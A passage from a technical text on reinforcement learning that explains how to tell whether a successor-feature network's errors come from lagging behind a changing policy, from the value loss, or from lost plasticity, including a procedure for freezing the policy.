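If the network scores poorly against the matrix for the current policy, the researcher can compare it with matrices from 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 updates earlier. A clear improvement at one delay suggests that the network has learned to predict successor features but lags behind the policy. If matrices from later checkpoints, used as a control, score just as well as the earlier ones, the improvement is probably not due to lag. In each comparison, the researcher should multiply the matrix by the network's current base features, Φ, so that changes in Φ are not mistaken for a delay in ψ.

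When the policy switches back and forth, an average may fit better than the successor matrix of any single policy. The researcher can average the successor matrices, which suits a network that slowly blends its past forecasts. Another option is to average the transition matrices and compute a successor matrix from the result, which describes an agent that mixes its past policies at every step. The two methods can give different results, as the earlier corridor example of left-going and right-going agents showed.

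An averaged policy may even describe the agent's real behaviour better. The exact SR assumes that the policy never changes again, but an agent that updates its network every 16 steps acts under about six successive policies in a hundred steps. Its expected discounted visits are

I + γP₁ + γ²P₁P₂ + γ³P₁P₂P₃ + …

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the transition matrices at successive steps. No single checkpoint's matrix equals this sum unless the policy stays fixed.

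Some delay can be useful. In their 2026 work on gradually changing environments, Chua and colleagues gave an agent several copies of its successor-feature network, arranged in a chain. Only the first copy trains on the Simple SF losses. After each update, every copy moves slightly towards its neighbours. Copies further along the chain move more slowly, so the first copy is always pulled towards its earlier state.

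The tests used a 3D maze, where the probability that a random action replaced the agent's choice drifted between 0 and 0.45, and simulated robots whose mass drifted. Agents with the chain generally collected more reward than agents without it, and six or nine copies worked better than three. Resetting parts of the network to help it learn new things was less effective. The benefit depended on how much the environment changed. When a robot's mass varied only mildly, applying the chain to ordinary action values worked better than applying it to successor features.

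These results measure reward and learning speed, so they do not show whether the chain made the forecasts more accurate. An agent could collect more reward with the chain while its forecasts matched the exact matrix for its current policy less closely. A slippery gridworld would allow a direct test, because the experimenter sets the slip probability and could compute the exact matrix at any point in training. The slower copies might best match matrices from earlier in training, although averaging a network's weights is not the same as averaging its forecasts.

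### Freezing the policy

The most direct way to separate a delay from a failure to learn is to stop the target from moving:

1. Save a copy of the network and its task vector, and use this copy to define the frozen policy.
2. Compute the exact matrix for that policy once.
3. Collect steps from every part of the maze, including steps that the frozen policy would not take.
4. Continue training the original network, using the frozen policy's next action in the target instead of the maximum.
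5. Track the error against the exact feature target, both along w and at right angles to it.

The policy used in the target must be frozen along with the agent's behaviour, because otherwise the maximum in the target would keep changing with the network's values. Schaul and colleagues found this kind of change, called policy churn, even when training on fixed data. Data collection also needs care, because agents in their experiments often stopped learning when they had neither random actions nor churn to make them explore. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* cites a related condition for tables, whose estimates converge to a fixed policy's values if training keeps updating every state-action pair, but deep networks have no such guarantee.

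*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* is a recent precedent, although it measured values instead of successor features. In the four-room maze, the method held its first policy fixed for 30 rounds while a second policy explored. This provided data from the distant room containing the goal, which improved the estimate of the first policy's value. The agent eventually found the optimal policy, whereas standard PPO changed its policy based on poor early estimates and stopped visiting the places where new data would have corrected them.

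For a successor-feature agent, the base features and w should also stay fixed at first. If the error then falls close to zero, the earlier mismatch was mostly due to delay. The researcher can let the base features train again in a second run to see how much of the delay they cause.

If the error stays large, the gap in the value loss may be the cause. The researcher can repeat the run with the SF-TD loss, which is safe here because the base features are fixed. If the error orthogonal to w disappears only with the SF-TD loss, the value loss caused it.

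A network may also have lost its plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found this in DQN and a related agent, Rainbow, when their environment kept changing. Eventually only a tiny fraction of the network's units were active. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found the same problem in agents that learn only from their current policy's experience, including in gridworlds. To check for it, the researcher can train a newly initialised network on the same frozen policy, base features and data. If the new network learns accurate successor features and the old one does not, the loss function and data were adequate, and the old network's training history is the likely cause of its errors.
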